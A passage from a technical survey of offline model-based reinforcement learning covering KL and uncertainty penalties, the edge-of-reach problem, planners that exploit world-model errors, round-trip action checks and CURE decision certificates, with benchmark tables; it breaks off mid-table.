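$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\hat J(x)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_b), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_b) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_b(x)}\right]$$

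The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The solution is

$$p^*(x) = \frac{p_b(x)\,\exp\big(\hat J(x)/\beta\big)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, substitute $p^*$ into the objective, which becomes $\beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$ and is highest at $p = p^*$. The exponential weights are those of MPPI, applied to plans drawn from the behaviour policy.

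If the operator chose one plan 99 times as often as another, the rarer plan's predicted return must be $\beta\ln 99$ (about $4.6\beta$) higher for the two to become equally likely. A plan that the operator never chose keeps a probability of zero, whatever return the model predicts.

Another theorem by Janner and colleagues gives a guarantee for full-length rollouts. For rewards of at most 1, it simplifies to

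$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi) - \frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_m + 4\,\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_m$ is now the model's error on the behaviour policy's own data, which a held-out test can estimate. Pinsker's inequality says that $\epsilon_\pi$ is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$ if the KL divergence is at most $D$ in every state. A divergence of 0.02 thus allows $\epsilon_\pi = 0.1$ and, at $\gamma = 0.99$, a loss of 4,000. The guarantee is informative only for policies that hardly differ from the behaviour policy.

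The KL penalty depends on how rare a plan is in the data, regardless of how well the model predicts its outcome. If 1 per cent of a million recorded pushes are corner pushes, the model has 10,000 examples of them, which may be plenty for accurate predictions. As more recordings accumulated at that rate, an uncertainty penalty would shrink but the KL penalty would not.

Yu and colleagues tested how far a planner can go beyond its training data and still benefit. They took recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run and changed the reward to favour jumping. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward. MOPO reached 4,017, and MBPO, which also uses a world model but has no penalty, reached 2,971. BRAC-v, which penalises divergence from the behaviour policy, reached 871. It has no world model, so its penalty may not explain the whole gap between it and MOPO.

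### Penalties that are not bounds

MOPO's proof requires $u$ to exceed the model's error everywhere. In practice, the algorithm sets $u$ to the largest spread predicted by any ensemble member for the next state. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this choice has no theoretical guarantee, and they treat $\lambda$ as a setting to tune. The resulting penalty can be large for a push that has a noisy outcome but is well covered by the data, and it can fail to penalise one that was never tried.

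Penalties that are too small can change which plan the planner picks. If the estimates of possible error in the block example were too small by a factor of 8.3, as the one-step disagreement was in Singh's robot ensemble, plan A would score −2.07 and plan B −1.13, and the planner would pick the corner push instead.

The problem with a graded penalty that is certain to be large enough is that it forbids unknown actions almost as strictly as HALT does. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calculates that, outside the data, the penalty would have to be about as large as the highest possible return. The formula for $\lambda$ gives a similar result, with a penalty of 99 for a single step at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $u = 1$.

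Users therefore tune the penalty. In benchmark studies, they usually pick the setting that does best in the real environment, but someone who has only recorded data cannot do that.

A pessimistic policy also avoids thinly covered regions where the true value is high, as Steier notes. Suppose one of the ten uncovered plans in the earlier example is better than all the others by 1. The unpenalised planner picks it about 34 per cent of the time, but a penalty of three standard deviations reduces that to about 2 per cent.

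### The edge-of-reach problem

MOPO's theory assumes full-length rollouts in the model, but the practical algorithm uses short ones, as in MBPO. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this difference can make a planner fail even if its model is perfect.

The trouble lies in how the value function learns. For each stored transition from $s$ to $s'$, the algorithm makes the update

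$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

This corrects the value at $s$ using the value at $s'$. A state that rollouts can reach only on their last step appears in the data as $s'$ but never as $s$, so nothing corrects its value.

Suppose the recorded block positions run from 0 to 10 centimetres, each push moves the block by at most 1 centimetre, and rollouts last three steps. A rollout can reach 13 centimetres only on its last step. If the network's initial guess at position 13 is 50 too high, the updates pass on an error of 49.5 to position 12, 49.0 to position 11 and 48.5 to position 10. The policy then learns to push towards 13, which brings more such states into the data.

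Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true simulator and left everything else unchanged. This made all uncertainty penalties zero, so the methods that rely on them became identical. On three datasets for a two-legged walker, scores fell from between 88 and 115 to below 8, on a scale where an expert scores 100. Scores barely changed on two of three cheetah datasets. Correcting the values of 0.4 per cent of states during training fixed the same failure in a simple two-dimensional task.

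To address this, RAVL trains several value functions and uses their lowest estimate for $s'$. The estimates disagree most at states whose values are never updated. With the true simulator, RAVL scored between 76 and 109 on all nine datasets, and with learned models it roughly matched the best methods of the time.

Sims and colleagues conclude that earlier penalties worked largely by accident, since model uncertainty also tends to be high at the edge of reach. Their evidence comes from benchmarks where learned models are already very accurate. When the model is poor, a planner may need both kinds of pessimism.

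### Averaging over plausible models

A Bayesian planner does not assume the worst. It puts a probability on each model that could have produced the data, called the *posterior*, and maximises the average return:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{m\sim\text{posterior}}\big[J_m(\pi)\big] \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \max_\pi\,\min_m\; J_m(\pi)$$

If the posterior over models is correct, averaging a plan's predicted return over it removes the optimizer's curse without a penalty, because the average equals the expected real return given the data. Uehara and Sun analyse an algorithm that repeatedly samples a model from the posterior and improves the policy a little in that model. Its guarantee holds on average over the prior, which is weaker than their worst-case result.

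In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) use two slot-machine arms to illustrate the benefit of trying an unfamiliar option. The recordings cover only one arm, which pays 1 on half of its pulls, and the agent gets 100 pulls. A sufficiently pessimistic agent never tries the other arm and earns about 50. An agent that tries the unknown arm ten times, and stays with it only if it pays more than five times, earns about 47 if that arm pays 20 per cent of the time and about 79 if it pays 80 per cent.

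This works because the agent can observe its results and change course, which requires a policy that depends on the history and not just the current state. A robot that breaks on its first bad push cannot change course.

Their algorithm, NEUBAY, approximates the posterior with 100 models and follows a single one throughout each rollout. It has no penalty, so it relies on long rollouts to limit the effect of inflated values like those at the edge of reach. After $H$ steps, the estimated value of the final state is weighted by $\gamma^H$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this weight is 95 per cent after 5 steps and under 1 per cent after 500.

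NEUBAY stops a rollout when disagreement exceeds the highest level in the recordings. Unlike HALT, it adds no penalty for stopping, and it uses the value function to estimate the rest of the return. On most tasks, a quarter of the rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. When Ni and colleagues lowered the cut-off to the 90th percentile of disagreement across the recorded steps, the average score on 12 walking and running datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. This contradicts the usual advice to keep rollouts short, but only for a planner that has no penalty and whose cut-off adapts to each state.

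NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. Adding a mild penalty barely changed its average score, but on one narrow hopper dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. Averaging over an ensemble does not remove an optimistic error that all its members share.

### Benchmark scores then and now

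Most of these methods have published scores on D4RL, a public collection of recorded tasks. The table gives averages over its 12 walking and running datasets, where 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert. The 2020 column comes from the MOPO and MOReL papers, and the later one from Ni and colleagues.

| Method | Approach | 2020 | 2025 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPO | short rollouts, no penalty | 23.5 | – |
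| BRAC-v | stays near the behaviour policy, no model | 31.4 | – |
| MOPO | penalty on reward | 36.6 | 70.3 |
| CQL | pessimistic values, no model | 54.9 | 61.6 |
| MOReL | cut-off with HALT | 64.4 | – |
| MOBILE | penalty from model uncertainty | – | 80.0 |
| NEUBAY | average over models | – | 80.1 |
| VIPO | pessimistic, with a model | – | 83.6 |

The columns are not directly comparable because later papers use a newer version of the datasets, and MOPO's average nearly doubled between the two versions. In 2020, MOPO beat unpenalised MBPO on 11 of the 12 datasets, which is stronger evidence for the penalty than the averages are.

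In the newer comparison, pessimistic methods keep a small lead on these tasks and a much larger one on mazes that a simulated ant must cross, where the best pessimistic model-based method averages 64.9 and NEUBAY averages 28.8. Adding an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY lowered its maze scores further, so a lack of caution does not explain the gap. Ni and colleagues attribute it to narrow data, frequent contact with walls and rewards that arrive only at the goal.

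## Plans that fool the model: measurements and repairs in visual planners

Benchmark scores usually describe whole episodes, in which replanning can make up for a failed search. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, looked at single searches instead. They ran a planner once on each problem and executed its current plan in a simulator after every iteration, always from the same starting state. This shows whether more search improves the plan.

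The main example is the Wall task, where an agent must pass through a door to reach the position shown in a goal image. The world model, DINO-WM, predicts the features that a pretrained encoder would compute for future images. It makes one prediction for each block of five actions, and a plan has five blocks. The planner, CEM, drew 300 candidate plans in each of 30 iterations and refitted its distribution to the best 30. It used the mean of that distribution as the plan.

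Over 148 problems, the success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and to 0.28 with 60. The predicted cost kept falling during the 30 iterations, but the real cost, computed from the image the agent reached, rose after iteration 11. The declines were smaller with LeWM, a world model that learns its own image encoder. Its success rate fell from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, another navigation task.

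Tian and colleagues also executed 50 candidates from a single iteration on Wall and compared their predicted and real costs. At iteration 10, the difference in real cost between two candidates was on average 85 per cent of the predicted difference. By iteration 20 it was only 44 per cent, so CEM was choosing candidates mostly on model error.

### How often a search loses a working plan

An adversarial example is an input that someone has optimised until a classifier mislabels it. By analogy, Tian and colleagues call a plan *adversarial* if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but its execution fails. The *adversarial rate* of a planner is

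$$\frac{\text{problems solved at some iteration but failed by the final plan}}{\text{problems solved at some iteration}}$$

On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems at some iteration, but its final plan failed on 64 of them (52 per cent). Wherever the earlier successful plan and the final failing plan could be compared, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost, so keeping the plan with the lowest predicted cost would not have helped.

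The rate counts a problem as solved if any of the thirty plans worked. At iteration 11, its best iteration, CEM solved about 83 problems, 39 fewer than the 122. The 52 per cent therefore reflects both plans that switched between success and failure and the decline after iteration 11.

Tian and colleagues measured thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven lost 14 to 68 per cent of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8 per cent. The seven include all three world models tested and both CEM and MPPI, although earlier work had described CEM as comparatively robust to model error.

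The test needs about 50 problems with 30 iterations each, so it requires about 1,500 executions from exactly repeated starting states. This is easy in a simulator but impractical on most real robots.

### Why simple filters miss these plans

Some adversarial plans contain actions larger than any in the training data, so one remedy is to clip every sampled action to the recorded range. On Wall, clipping lowered the adversarial rate from 52 to 37 per cent and raised success from 0.39 to 0.52. On Cube, where only 3 per cent of planned actions were outside the range before clipping, the adversarial rate stayed at 16 per cent and success fell from 0.64 to 0.61. Each action in the remaining adversarial plans is within the recorded range, but the model still mispredicts the sequence.

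Another remedy is to compute a warning score for each plan. Tian and colleagues judged scores by AUROC, the probability that a failing plan gets a higher score than a working one, so 0.5 is chance. The predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the last predicted state to its nearest neighbour in the training data did slightly worse than chance on both tasks. They also tested other novelty detectors and two scores based on the size of the actions, but no score exceeded 0.63.

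Scores based on the prediction fail because the search has already optimised that prediction to resemble the goal. The predicted future is therefore realistic, even though the planned actions don't lead to it. On Cube, 95 per cent of the adversarial plans ended in a predicted state as close to the training data as a real image would be. On Wall, all but one did.

### Reading the actions back

This suggests comparing the actions with the prediction. An *inverse dynamics model* takes two consecutive states and estimates the action between them. In *ACID*, Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026) apply one to each predicted transition and add the mismatch between the estimated and planned actions to the planning cost. They report better planning across four world models and six tasks. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict observations and actions together, and found that a similar consistency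 separates successful from failed rollouts on many tasks.

DINO-WM and LeWM make the comparison harder because they predict only one state per block of five actions. Suppose an agent moves along a line and its position changes in proportion to each action. The blocks (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) both add up to 2, so they move the agent to the same place. The states before and after a block therefore determine the sum of the five actions but not each action, much as the recordings in the feedback example determined $a - 0.8b$ but not $a$ and $b$ separately.

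If all orderings are equally common in the data, the best estimate of each action is 0.4. Comparing each block with this estimate, action by action, gives a squared mismatch of 1.2 for the uneven block and zero for the even one, although the model may predict both correctly. A penalty on this mismatch therefore favours evenly spread actions, whether or not the plan works. On TwoRoom, a network explained 96 per cent of the variance in the block sums, but it estimated single actions no better than always guessing their mean would.

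Tian and colleagues therefore compare only the sums. Their *round-trip check* trains a small network $g$ on consecutive real images, after encoding, to estimate the sum $s(a_t)$ of each block $a_t$. For a plan $a$ with $H$ blocks and predicted states $\hat z_t$, the mismatch and the new cost are

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big\|g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\big\|^2, \qquad \tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \lambda\,r(a)$$

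Here $\hat c$ is the original predicted cost. The weight $\lambda$ is a constant $\beta$ times the ratio of the standard deviation of $\hat c$ to that of $r$, both taken over the candidates in the current iteration. As in ACID, this puts the two terms on the same scale, so the user only has to choose $\beta$. The mismatch can help without identifying every bad plan. It only has to be enough larger for the adversarial plan than for the working one to outweigh the adversarial plan's lower predicted cost.

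The table gives success rates for a single search without replanning. For MPPI, the adversarial rate is for the mean plan, and the success rates are for a sampled plan.

| Task | World model | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | CEM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Reacher | LeWM | CEM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
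| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Cube | LeWM | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Cube | LeWM | CEM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | CEM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| PushT | LeWM | CEM | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | CEM | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | CEM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| PushT | DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

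The check helped most where searches had been losing many working plans, and it sometimes hurt performance where they had been losing few. The gain was small on Reacher, a two-link arm. This fits the theory, because Reacher's actions are joint torques, whose effects don't simply add up within a block.

The check cut CEM's adversarial rate on Wall from 52 to 10 per cent. Comparing single actions, as ACID does, raised success to only 0.64. Neither version changes the world model, whereas Agrawal and colleagues retrain it on perturbed trajectories. The check added 0.2 per cent to planning time on Wall and 3.1 per cent on Cube.

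The check helps less when the planner can replan. It still raised success on Cube from 0.70 to 0.81. On Wall it raised success only from 0.88 to 0.89, because the standard procedure stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans get worse, and then allows a second plan.

### Wrong labels in the Wall data

The largest failures came from an inconsistency in the Wall recordings that Tian and colleagues used. An action of size 1 shifts the agent by two units in the images, but by only one in the stored positions. DINO-WM learned both rates, so the position it predicts changes by only half as much as the agent actually moves. A planner relying on the predicted position would choose actions adding up to 10 to move 10 units, and the agent would move 20.

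After fine-tuning on positions corrected with the simulator, CEM succeeded on 82 per cent of the problems without any check, and its adversarial rate fell to 5 per cent. After the same fine-tuning on the original labels, it succeeded on only 42 per cent of a subset of 50 problems, so the extra training did not cause the improvement.

The Wall result is therefore weak evidence about thin coverage. The model's error affects ordinary actions too, and more recordings with the same labels would have reinforced it. The validation loss looked normal because the held-out data had the same fault. Penalising disagreement among five predictors raised success to 0.61, less than the check did, perhaps because models trained on the same labels share the error. The label fault does not explain the failures on Cube or Reacher.

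### Can a stronger search pass the check?

A planner that minimises $\tilde c$ is still optimising against learned networks, so a longer search might find plans that satisfy both. Tian and colleagues tested larger search budgets:

| Candidates × iterations | Wall, CEM alone | Wall, with check | Cube, CEM alone | Cube, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 30 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 900 × 30 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
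| 300 × 60 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Tripling the number of candidates did no harm. Doubling the iterations on Wall lowered performance by 11 percentage points even with the check, though the decline was slower than without it. CEM and MPPI also use only each candidate's score. A gradient planner could attack the check more directly by differentiating through the inverse network as well as the world model. Tian and colleagues point out that attacks designed against a particular detector of adversarial images can get past it.

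Some wrong predictions pass the check even without an attack. Suppose the robot arm pushes a corner of the block, and the model correctly predicts the arm's movement but not the block's. The inverse network can infer the command from the arm's movement alone, so the mismatch is close to zero. The check misses the error because it compares the action with the predicted transition, not the real one.

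The inverse network's training data also matters, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *ATM*. They trained inverse networks on either real or predicted transitions and tested each on both. On TwoRoom, they also trained a world model with an extra loss that rewards predictions from which the action is easy to recover. The error in recovering actions fell from 0.80 to 0.08 on the model's predictions but stayed at about 0.79 on real transitions. Networks trained on these predictions did much worse on real transitions.

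A world model receives the action as an input, so it can copy the action into its output in a form that real images don't contain. An inverse network trained on those outputs would find the action in almost any prediction, right or wrong. Tian and colleagues avoid this by training their inverse network on real images. On Cube, Chen and colleagues raised success from 74 to 84 per cent by making actions easier to recover from real transitions. Doing the same for predicted transitions raised it only to 78 per cent.

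### Judging candidates instead of optimising them

A planner can also rely less on search. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied H-JEPA, a visual planner whose upper levels choose subgoals and whose bottom level chooses controls. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot crosses a maze, H-JEPA's gradient search takes up to 90 steps per level. Over 720 saved states, the first 10 steps reduced the real distance error from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps, the real error was 23.4, and the gap between the real and predicted errors had grown from 8.6 to 16.7.

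Ranking a fixed set of plans requires less of a model than improving one. Write the predicted cost as $C_{\text{pred}}(a) = C_{\text{true}}(a) - \epsilon(a)$. An error shared by all the candidates leaves their ranking unchanged. Gradient descent instead follows

$$-\nabla C_{\text{pred}}(a) = -\nabla C_{\text{true}}(a) + \nabla\epsilon(a)$$

so it depends on how fast the error changes. An error of $0.1\sin(100a)$ never exceeds 0.1, but its slope can reach 10.

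To test this, Liu and colleagues took eight candidates from each of three sources at 300 saved states. Before executing each candidate, they reset the simulator to exactly the same state.

| Source of candidates | Rank correlation of predicted and real error | Model picks the best of eight | Real error of the pick | Average real minus predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
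| Recorded actions from similar states | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

Chance is 12.5 per cent, so the model could not rank the outputs of its own gradient search. This may be partly because eight finished searches have few large differences to detect. The model ranked recorded actions best, but these were not chosen for the current goal, and the chosen plan ended further from it.

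CriticJEPA gets its proposals from a generative network trained on recorded action sequences, each labelled with the state it actually reached. Given a state and a goal, the network produces a set of candidates, and CriticJEPA uses the unchanged world model to choose one. On AntMaze this raised success from 67.6 to 78.7 per cent with about one eightieth of the computation. Taking five gradient steps on each candidate, with a penalty for moving away from the original proposal, raised success to 89.1 per cent. In a test on one model, success peaked at two gradient steps and was lower after ten or twenty.

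The world model's contribution depends on the task. Executing a single proposal without using the model solved 44.7 per cent of AntMaze episodes but every Cube and FourRoom episode. On those two tasks, the gain over gradient search shows that the recorded behaviour was good enough to imitate, but it is no evidence that the model evaluates proposals well.

Recorded transitions can also supply a starting point for an ordinary search. In *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use an inverse dynamics model to propose a sequence of actions towards the goal, then start CEM from that sequence. For goals 50 steps away, this raised the average success rate by 16 percentage points with 9,000 rollouts per search and by 27 points with 300.

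### Searching a learned action space

*Skill-JEPA* keeps the standard planner but changes the variables it searches over. An encoder compresses each recorded sequence of four actions into a short code called a *skill*, and a decoder turns the skill back into actions suited to the current state. The world model predicts the effects of skills, and CEM searches over them. For a walking robot, a random skill decodes to something like coordinated leg movement, whereas random raw commands produce twitching.

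Training pulls the skills towards the Gaussian distribution $\pi_0$ from which the planner draws its first candidates. Let $q_s$ be the distribution of skills in the data at state $s$, and let $e(s,l)$ be the prediction error for skill $l$, which is at most $B$. Pinsker's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{l\sim\pi_0}[e(s,l)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{l\sim q_s}[e(s,l)] + B\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q_s\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

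If the two distributions match at every state, the model is as accurate on the planner's first candidates as on its training data.

Across three world models and four tasks, planning with skills instead of raw actions raised average success on goals 80 steps away from 42 to 62 per cent. On AntMaze goals two cells away, success rose from 0.4 to 38 per cent. The gains disappeared when training omitted the KL term, and starting CEM from a Gaussian fitted to the resulting skills did not restore them. That Gaussian is fitted to skills from all states together, but the skills for any one state may cover only a small part of it. Skills generally made the model more accurate on the planner's first candidates but not on recorded actions.

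The bound covers only one prediction step and the candidates drawn before refinement. During refinement, CEM can move away from the data again. On Two-Rooms with goals 80 steps away, picking the best of 9,000 skill sequences drawn from the initial Gaussian succeeded 94 per cent of the time, while CEM, using the same number of rollouts over 30 iterations, succeeded 69 per cent of the time. Refinement helped on Push-T, where CEM succeeded 33 per cent of the time and the single round of sampling 22 per cent.

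## Certificates for trusting a single decision

A *certificate* is a computed bound which shows that, if its assumptions hold, a decision is no more than a given tolerance worse than a stated alternative. It helps an engineer judge whether a robot should carry out the plan it has just chosen, which can't be determined from a high success rate over many problems. A certificate applies to a comparison between actions, and one model can support some comparisons but not others.

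*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows this with small examples. Suppose push A moves the block onto the mark 50 per cent of the time and push B 49.5 per cent of the time, but the model predicts 50.5 per cent for B. The total variation error is only 0.01, yet the model ranks the two pushes wrongly. Now suppose a model predicts the block's movement perfectly but is always wrong about whether a lamp on the table is lit. The real and predicted states never match, so the total variation error is 1, the maximum. But if the lamp doesn't affect the reward, the model still gives every plan its exact value.

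The same data can also be enough to settle one comparison but not another. If A succeeds 25 per cent of the time, C 75 per cent, and B somewhere between 24 and 26 per cent, switching from A to C is clearly an improvement, but switching from A to B may not be.

For a candidate policy $\pi_1$ and a reference policy $\pi_0$, let $E_1$ and $E_0$ be upper limits on the model's error in predicting their returns. Then

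$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_0) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi_1) - \hat J(\pi_0) - E_1 - E_0$$

The candidate is certainly better if its predicted advantage exceeds the two errors combined.

### From a regret bound to a certificate

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, build such a certificate for planners that use video models. Their method is called CURE, short for Certify, Upweight, Rollout, Explore. The planner takes a scene $x$, generates videos of what each candidate action would do, and commits to one action for the whole video. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the real expected utility of an action, $\hat u(x,a)$ the model's prediction of it, and $\delta = \mu - \hat u$ the error.

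Let $\pi^*$ be the planner that always picks the best action $a^*$, and let $\hat u_\pi(x)$ be the predicted utility of the actual planner $\pi$. The regret of $\pi$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat u(x,a^*) - \hat u_\pi(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \big(\pi^*(a\mid x) - \pi(a\mid x)\big)\,\delta(x,a)\Big]$$

The probabilities in each planner add up to 1, so an error shared by all actions in a scene cancels out of the second part. We can therefore replace $\delta$ with $\bar\delta$, the error minus its average over the scene's candidate actions. Now let $\alpha_\pi = \pi/\pi_b$ be the ratio of the planner's action probabilities to those of the behaviour policy, and let $\|f\|^2$ be the average of $f^2$ over the recorded data. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the regret bound:

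$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\|\alpha_{\pi^*} - \alpha_\pi\| + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat u(x,a^*) - \hat u_\pi(x)\big], \qquad \varepsilon = \|\bar\delta\|$$

The distance between the two ratios is large if the planners differ on actions that are rare in the data. This distance plays a role similar to that of a coverage coefficient.

Nobody can compute this bound, because the best planner is unknown. CURE therefore compares its planner with each fixed action $b$ in turn, using estimates of the error and the ratios:

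$$\mathrm{Cert}_b = g_b - \hat\varepsilon\,\rho_b, \qquad g_b = \mathbb{E}_x[\hat u_\pi(x)] - \mathbb{E}_x[\hat u(x,b)], \qquad \rho_b = \|\hat\alpha_\pi - \hat\alpha_b\|$$

For each action $b$, CURE computes $\mathrm{Cert}_b$, which is the predicted gain $g_b$ over always taking $b$, minus the model error times a support distance $\rho_b$. It certifies the model if $\mathrm{Cert}_b$ is above $-\tau$ for every $b$, where $\tau$ is the tolerance. Passing this test does not bound the full regret, because always taking the same action is a weaker competitor than choosing the best action for each scene.

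### A small case

Suppose all scenes are alike and the data contain 1,000 clips, of which 900 show a default push, 90 a side push and 10 a corner push. The model predicts utilities of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.60, so the planner picks the side push. Let the estimated error be 0.05 and the tolerance 0.1. For two fixed actions with recorded frequencies $p$ and $q$, the support distance is $\sqrt{1/p + 1/q}$.

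| Side push compared with | Predicted gain | Error × distance | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default push | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| Corner push, 10 clips | 0.15 | 0.527 | −0.377 |
| Corner push, 110 clips | 0.15 | 0.236 | −0.086 |

With the original data, the side push is certifiably better than the default, but the corner push might be better still by more than the tolerance, so the certificate fails. A hundred more corner clips would bring that possible gap within tolerance if the predictions and the error estimate stayed the same, as would a model with less than half the error.

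CURE's single-scene version drops the average over $x$ and skips actions whose ratio exceeds a cap $M$. With a cap of 20, it would skip the corner push, whose ratio is 100, and the side push would pass with the original 1,000 clips. A certified decision can therefore be worse than an action that is rare in the data. The single-scene version also uses one error estimate for all scenes, so its deduction may be too small where the model is unusually inaccurate.

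### What CURE does next

CURE begins by testing three versions of the world model, all with the same architecture and training data. The first uses standard training. The second gives more weight to rare actions, using ADIGen, a method from *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (Kim, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The third continues the second version's training but gives more weight to the actions the planner tends to choose.

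ADIGen needs the ratio between a target distribution $\nu$, here uniform over the actions, and the behaviour policy. Dividing by an estimated probability is unstable when the probability is tiny, so ADIGen fits the ratio directly by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\alpha^2\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[\alpha\big]$$

which is smallest at $\alpha = \nu/\pi_b$. It also trains an auxiliary model of the outcomes and applies the weights only to the difference between the loss on real outcomes and the loss on the auxiliary model's outcomes. The resulting bias depends on the product of the errors in the weights and in the auxiliary model, so it is small if either is accurate. But ADIGen requires *overlap*, which rules out target actions that the behaviour policy never takes.

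If several versions pass, CURE keeps the one with the largest margin. If none does, it looks for actions with too little support and collects new clips in proportion to each action's shortfall. With $n$ clips and $|\mathcal B|$ candidate actions, the shortfall of action $b$ is

$$d(x,b) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{n}{|\mathcal B|\,M} - n\,\hat\pi_b(b\mid x)\right\}$$

The first term in the difference is the number of clips an action needs to count as supported, and the second is roughly the number it already has. In the small case with $M = 20$, the corner push is about 7 clips short, and an untried push would be about 17 short. These shortfalls only set each action's share of the collection budget, and the certificate may need many more clips than this to pass.

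Once a model passes, CURE evaluates individual scenes. In each scene, it keeps every action whose predicted utility is within $2\hat\varepsilon$ of the best. If only one action remains, the planner takes it. If a remaining action lacks support, CURE collects clips of it. Otherwise, it doubles the number of videos per remaining action and adds more candidates that have support, until only one action remains or the computing budget runs out.

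### Results on robot and physics tasks

Kim and colleagues tested CURE on a simulated ball kicked through gusts of wind, a simulated arm with and without a block to push, and Language-Table, where a robot pushes blocks across a table. Language-Table has a simulated version and one with real video. In each task, the behaviour policy usually took a default action, and took other actions in 25 per cent of clips at high support, 5 per cent at partial support and 0.5 per cent at low support. Regret is 0 for the best available action and averages 1 for a random one.

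On simulated Language-Table, 22 per cent of decisions passed the certificate. Their average regret was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Higher video quality did not indicate better decisions. When Kim and colleagues selected the top 22 per cent by PSNR, a standard measure of pixel accuracy, the selected decisions had a regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest.

Part of the certificate's advantage comes from pooling the three support levels. It passed 37 per cent of decisions at high support but only 4 per cent at low support, so it was partly separating good datasets from bad ones. The rank correlation between certificate and regret was −0.67 across all decisions. Within a single trained model it was −0.40, still far stronger than PSNR's −0.03. The result also held for CogVideoX-2B, a much larger pretrained video model, where the correlation was −0.38 at a fixed support level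 and random seed.

More search helped only where the data gave the model some support. At partial support, scoring 128 candidate actions instead of 16 cut the regret of the retargeted model (the third version) from 0.39 to 0.18. At low support, the standard model's regret went from 0.75 to 0.77. Generating more videos per action followed a similar pattern, because averaging removes random variation in the predictions but not a systematic error.

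Reweighting also had limits. On simulated Language-Table at partial support, it lowered regret from 0.25 to 0.17, and retargeting lowered it to 0.14, but at low support all three versions had regret between 0.72 and 0.73. Reweighting did help at low support in the ball task and on real video, but it increased regret when the arm had to push a block and support was partial or high. CURE kept the standard model in those cases.

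New clips made the largest difference at low support. On simulated Language-Table, a budget of 300 clips reduced regret from 0.73 to about 0.3, and the choice of clips mattered:

| How the 300 clips were chosen | Regret afterwards |
|---|---|
| Where support was missing (CURE) | 0.30 |
| Evenly across actions | 0.31 |
| The action the model ranked best | 0.34 |
| Where the model was most uncertain | 0.38 |
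| More from the behaviour policy | 0.38 |
| The regularised planner's own choices | 0.41 |

Collecting data evenly did nearly as well as CURE because almost every action lacked data. When the budget had to cover all three support levels, CURE reached a regret of 0.13 with 600 clips, while splitting the clips evenly between the levels took 900 to reach the same regret.

The next table averages results over four of the tasks, leaving out the arm without a block. The ensemble lower bound is a rule that uses ten world models to score each action pessimistically. It had the same data as CURE, including the 300 new clips at low support.

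| Method | Low support | Partial support | High support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.693 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| Upweight only | 0.626 | 0.253 | 0.173 |
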